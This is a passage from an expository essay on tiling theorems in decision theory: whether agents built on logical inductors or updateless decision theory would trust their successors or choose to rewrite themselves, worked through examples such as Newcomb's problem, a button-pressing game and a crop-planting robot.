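Step 3 relies on trust in later beliefs. Step 1 further assumes that the agent values "whatever I choose next" the same as the particular action it then chooses. This assumption can fail in an environment that simulates the agent and gives a reward of 0 for the action the simulated agent takes and 1 for the other. The agent learns to give each action a probability of about one half, so it expects a reward of about 0.5 from either action but 0 from "whatever I choose". The theorem needs the value of "whatever I choose" to match the value of the chosen action even when B made some of the recent choices.

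Since utility depends only on the choices, the agent can always recompute what a different choice would have yielded. These counterfactuals, which other agents lacked, let it get five-and-ten right and learn to cross Troll Bridge. But when it recomputes its past rounds of Newcomb's problem, it must hold the predictor's guess fixed, so it finds that two boxes would always have paid more and learns to take both. The theorem thus excludes the problems in which an agent most plausibly wants to rewrite itself.

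Diffractor listed nine obstacles to a more general result. One is that B has to be blind. If B consults its surroundings or the inductor's own prices, the agent can't work out B's choices in advance and the proof fails. The agent has therefore learned to trust itself only over programs it can fully simulate, a case we shouldn't rely on under the Vingean principle.

The agent's memory is another obstacle. A logical inductor doesn't decide what to think about, so the proof gives its traders a list of the agent's past choices to help them find the relevant sentences. One could replace the older choices with "I did whatever I do", but trust then extends only as far as the explicit record. A later self that forgot that B was in charge would be reasoning about a past that did not happen.

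The result also covers only a fixed number of steps, because the assumption has to hold for every recent history, and the number of histories doubles with each step. Diffractor compares a longer chain to swimming to an island that keeps receding. You may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach the island, yet stay on the beach because you are not sure enough, at each stroke, that you would keep swimming.

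### Looking one step ahead

Diffractor tries to avoid the long chain in an August post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will run next, and it judges actions by conditional expectation. Diffractor asks whether the agent would ever prefer another program to a successor that, like itself, maximises expected utility.

If today's agent trusts the expectations of a maximising successor, no rival program will look better to it. Tomorrow, the successor can work out what the rival would have done, do the same, and hand over to whatever program the rival would have chosen. The successor therefore expects at least as much from its own choice as from the rival's, so today's agent does too.

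The successor has to be able to copy a rival program's move. In Diffractor's example, the environment rewards you for performing the hamster dance, but you only half remember the steps, and another program knows them all. Unless your successor can read off that program's next move, you have a good reason to hand over to that program instead, even if the environment is fair.

The last step of the argument needs a conditional form of trust. Let φ be the sentence "I take action x today", and let U be the utility. Then the agent's expectations have to satisfy

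**E_today[E_tomorrow[U] | φ] = E_today[U | φ].**

Diffractor calls this property "emphatically false in general", and a small example confirms it. Let φ be a sentence that the agent thinks is 50% likely and whose truth nobody will ever reveal, and let U be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The agent's expectation of U tomorrow will be 0.5 whatever happens, so the left side is 0.5, while the right side is 1. If the agent learns by tomorrow whether φ is true, the left side is also 1.

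A commenter objected to the property because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its logic can't decide. Diffractor replied that φ describes the agent's own action, which the agent will have seen by the next day, and that the property may fail without such feedback. Diffractor later became less confident that the property holds for every condition and promised to work out where it fails.

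The proof also uses exact equalities, which logical inductors satisfy only in the limit. And it breaks if the agent explores, because tomorrow's agent would then sometimes take an action that isn't the best. But without exploration, the agent's conditional expectations for actions it rarely takes can have almost any value, as happened with the rich trader in five-and-ten. So the remedy for five-and-ten violates a premise of this proof. Diffractor noticed this conflict and left it unresolved.

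### Choosing as if in advance

*Understanding Trust* turns to a decision theory designed for cases like the counterfactual mugging. Updateless decision theory (UDT) asks which action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. A policy is a function from observations to actions, and π\* is the policy that the agent in fact follows. In Wei Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent responds to an observation o with

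π\*(o) = the action a that maximises E[u | π\*(o) = a],

where u is utility and the expectation uses the agent's prior, its beliefs before any observation. In the mugging, the observation is "heads", and the prior still gives tails a probability of one half. Paying has an expected utility of 45, so the agent pays.

Dai found that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask such an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, then ask again, telling it that this is its second choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If r is its probability that the other press is red, pressing red is worth $5r and pressing green is worth $10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two-thirds. Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, picks the whole policy at once and so presses green twice.

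A tiling theorem also needs an assumption about the world, because otherwise agents could receive lower utility just for not modifying themselves. Demski and colleagues assume *Policy Fairness*. Every action that rewrites the agent must have a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but leaves the agent unchanged, such as a robot pretending to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. Two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour must also have the same expected utility. An agent's utility can therefore depend on whether it walks east, but not on whether it is written in C++.

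With this assumption, the theorem for UDT 1.1 has a two-line proof. In any policy that includes rewriting, we can replace each rewriting action with its look-alike and put the later choices it would have forced directly into the policy. The agent's behaviour stays the same, and so does its expected utility, so rewriting is never strictly better.

Troll Bridge fails the fairness condition because the troll's response depends on the agent's reason for crossing. Theorems that assume fairness therefore don't apply to Troll Bridge, and the probabilistic agent would gain by rewiring itself beforehand to cross without consulting its probabilities.

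Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with the result for UDT 1.1, even in fair worlds, because a single calculation settles all of the agent's choices and it never has to rely on a later decision. Realistic agents have to do new calculations when a situation arises. UDT 1.0 is closer to a realistic agent, since it decides about each observation separately and may be unsure what it does after other observations.

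For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues add an assumption called *Policy Coordination*: if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged singly, must also look at least as good as the agent's own. The button problem violates this when the agent presses red twice, because pressing green twice is the better policy but green looks worse at each press. Suppose that the agent strictly prefers a rewriting action at some observation. Fairness implies that the policy without the rewriting is exactly as good. Policy Coordination then implies that this policy's action at that observation looks at least as good as the rewriting action, which contradicts the strict preference. So UDT 1.0 tiles too. But Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it considers its own decisions good, an assumption they call "bold and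 unjustifiable".

### A robot that plants and harvests

Their third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. Consider a robot that plants wheat or barley in spring and harvests early or late in autumn. Its prior gives these expected utilities:

| | Harvests early | Harvests late |
|---|---|---|
| Plants wheat | 6 | 10 |
| Plants barley | 4 | 7 |

In spring, the robot can also take action M, which is to plant wheat and rewrite itself to harvest late. Under the theorem, a rewriting action can fix only one other choice, and that choice can't itself be a rewriting. We can then compare M with simply planting wheat.

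1. *Fine-Grained Fairness* makes a rewriting action worth as much as its look-alike combined with the forced choice. M is therefore worth as much as planting wheat and harvesting late, which is 10.
2. This is no more than the best entry in the table, which is also 10.
3. Let h be the harvest time in the best combination, whichever that turns out to be. By an assumption called *Faith in Joint Argmax*, planting wheat, given that the robot harvests at time h, is worth at least as much as the best entry.
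4. By *Action Coordination*, the robot is certain that h is also the time it would pick if it considered the harvest alone. (Late is better than early with either crop, so the two do agree here.)
5. By *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*, the robot is certain that it will harvest at the time it picks in this way. So the condition in step 3 adds nothing to what it already knows, and planting wheat is worth at least 10.

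M offers no advantage. The robot never uses the fact that h is "late". It only knows how it will choose, so the argument respects the Vingean principle, unlike the theorem for UDT 1.1.

The limit on rewriting rules out most of what we would call self-improvement. Demski and colleagues think the limit can be loosened considerably, but not removed for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time.

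### Knowing the value of an unknown move

Step 3 is the weak point. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "rather strong" and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Suppose that the robot hasn't worked out which harvest time is best. It gives late an 80% probability and early 20%, and it values wheat at 10 if harvested late and 6 if harvested early, whichever time the calculation favors. Planting wheat is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Since M is worth 10, the robot rewires itself, although it would have harvested late anyway. Ordinary doubt about the result of its own calculation is enough to make it distrust itself, even without a bad successor.

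A robot in doubt can still meet the assumption if the result of the calculation gives it information about the options. Suppose that when late comes out best, a late harvest is worth 11, and that when early comes out best, an early harvest is worth 10 and a late one only 6. A late harvest is still worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10, so M is still worth 10. But planting wheat and leaving the harvest to the later calculation is now worth 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.8. This robot prefers to leave the choice open, like a farmer expecting a weather report. But in the theorem, the calculation compares the robot's own prior expectations, so the information has to be about what the robot already expects.

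The assumption also lets the agent overestimate its later choice by any amount, since it forbids only underestimates. A robot convinced that its later self will achieve 15 would never rewire itself, however badly that self chose. The agents that left the button for somebody else to press also trusted their successors too much, and a theorem of this form would not rule them out on that ground.

Step 3 also nests one expectation inside another, because the robot has expectations about a choice that depends on its expectations. Its prior must therefore be accurate about itself. Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano's 2013 logic, which has a reflection principle, but no computer can calculate its probabilities. An earlier version of the theorem, which they keep in an appendix, has the same nested expectations and also needs to assume that learning one choice never changes which action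 is best at another observation.

### Agents that have to calculate

No version exists yet for agents with limited computing power. Such agents face logical uncertainty, which Demski and colleagues prefer to call "computational uncertainty", and they expect a solution to build on logical induction. But an updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the outset. A logical inductor's earliest prices can be nonsense, and commitments based on them would be nonsense too.

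They want the agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever this is an advantage. A variant of the counterfactual mugging shows what this could mean. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you watch Omega toss it several times before the toss that counts. In one version, Omega's reward depends only on what you would do after the tosses you actually saw. If h is your updated probability of heads, paying costs 10h on average and gains 100(1 − h), so you should pay if h is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, h is 11/12, and you should refuse. In another version, the reward depends on how likely you are to pay across all the tosses you might have seen, and you should pay even after ten heads. So an updateless agent takes the tosses it saw into account if and only if Omega does so when predicting its choice.

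Applying this to calculations requires something to serve as the observation. Demski and colleagues propose the agent's full list of beliefs at a given time. But a sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices is longer than any the inductor has priced so far. Eisenstat's *Bayesian Logical Induction*, which they describe in an appendix, prices these long sentences so that each day's change in beliefs is an ordinary update on the new price list. For example, if φ is priced at 40 cents today and will be priced at either 70 or 20 cents tomorrow, the agent must give the two possible price lists probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, respectively.

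This rule is too permissive because it also lets the agent be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, in which case every real change is an update on something that had probability zero. Demski and colleagues consider the construction incomplete for this reason. They conjecture, but have not proved, that adding further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, such as requiring that the expectation of a sum equal the sum of the expectations and that belief in a general statement carry over to its instances.

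According to notes Demski posted on GitHub (abramdemski, 2025), Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal version. In the resulting paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its own computation, and rewriting is no longer a special kind of action that always works. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement.

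### Letting the error shrink

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken step 3 of the robot's argument. Its author, a mathematics doctoral student at the National Academy of Sciences who goes by Ed, posted it on a personal website. It is undated but was online by June 2026, and there is no sign that anyone has reviewed it.

It begins with an observation about the proof. If the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then it values rewriting itself at most ε more than staying as it is. The doubtful robot undervalued its own harvest by 0.8 and preferred M by 0.8, exactly the limit. An agent with small errors therefore has little reason to rewrite itself.

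Ed then uses the boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues to make the errors shrink. The agent faces the same pair of choices round after round, and each combination has a fixed average reward. Because such an agent has to test promising alternatives, the gap between the best combination and the one it takes, averaged over the rounds, goes to zero. The main claim is that the average advantage the agent sees in any rewriting action also goes to zero. Large errors can recur forever if they become rare enough.

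The claim keeps the fairness assumption and the limit to one forced choice. It also requires that the agent's beliefs about decision-relevant events be accurate in the long run, that one action be best whatever the agent does at the other observation, and that taking an action at one observation be no evidence about what the agent does at the other. Ed calls this last condition branch independence. It matters if, for example, action A yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other choice, and B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better either way, but if the agent always pairs A with the choice that yields 0.2 and B with the one that yields 0.8, B has the higher conditional expectation. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree in Newcomb's problem because of the same conflict, which branch independence rules out by assumption.

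Ed offers two ways to do without independence. The agent can settle for situations in which the action it favours is best whatever the other choices are, though this may keep it from the best outcome available. Or it can commit to trying every combination infinitely often, at a rate that falls to zero, which requires no condition on the table of rewards. Because a look-alike stands in for each rewriting action, the agent never has to rewrite itself irreversibly to learn. It still has to try every other action, including any that does permanent harm, which was the objection to exploration in five-and-ten.

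The theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because in each round the agent picks the best pair of actions together and values both "rewrite" and "leave alone" at that round's prices. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the values at the start, but there is also no later self that has thought for longer and reached its own conclusions. In that respect the agent resembles UDT 1.1 more than UDT 1.0. Ed leaves open the case where the successor runs its own logical inductor, because the proof would then have to compare two sets of prices.
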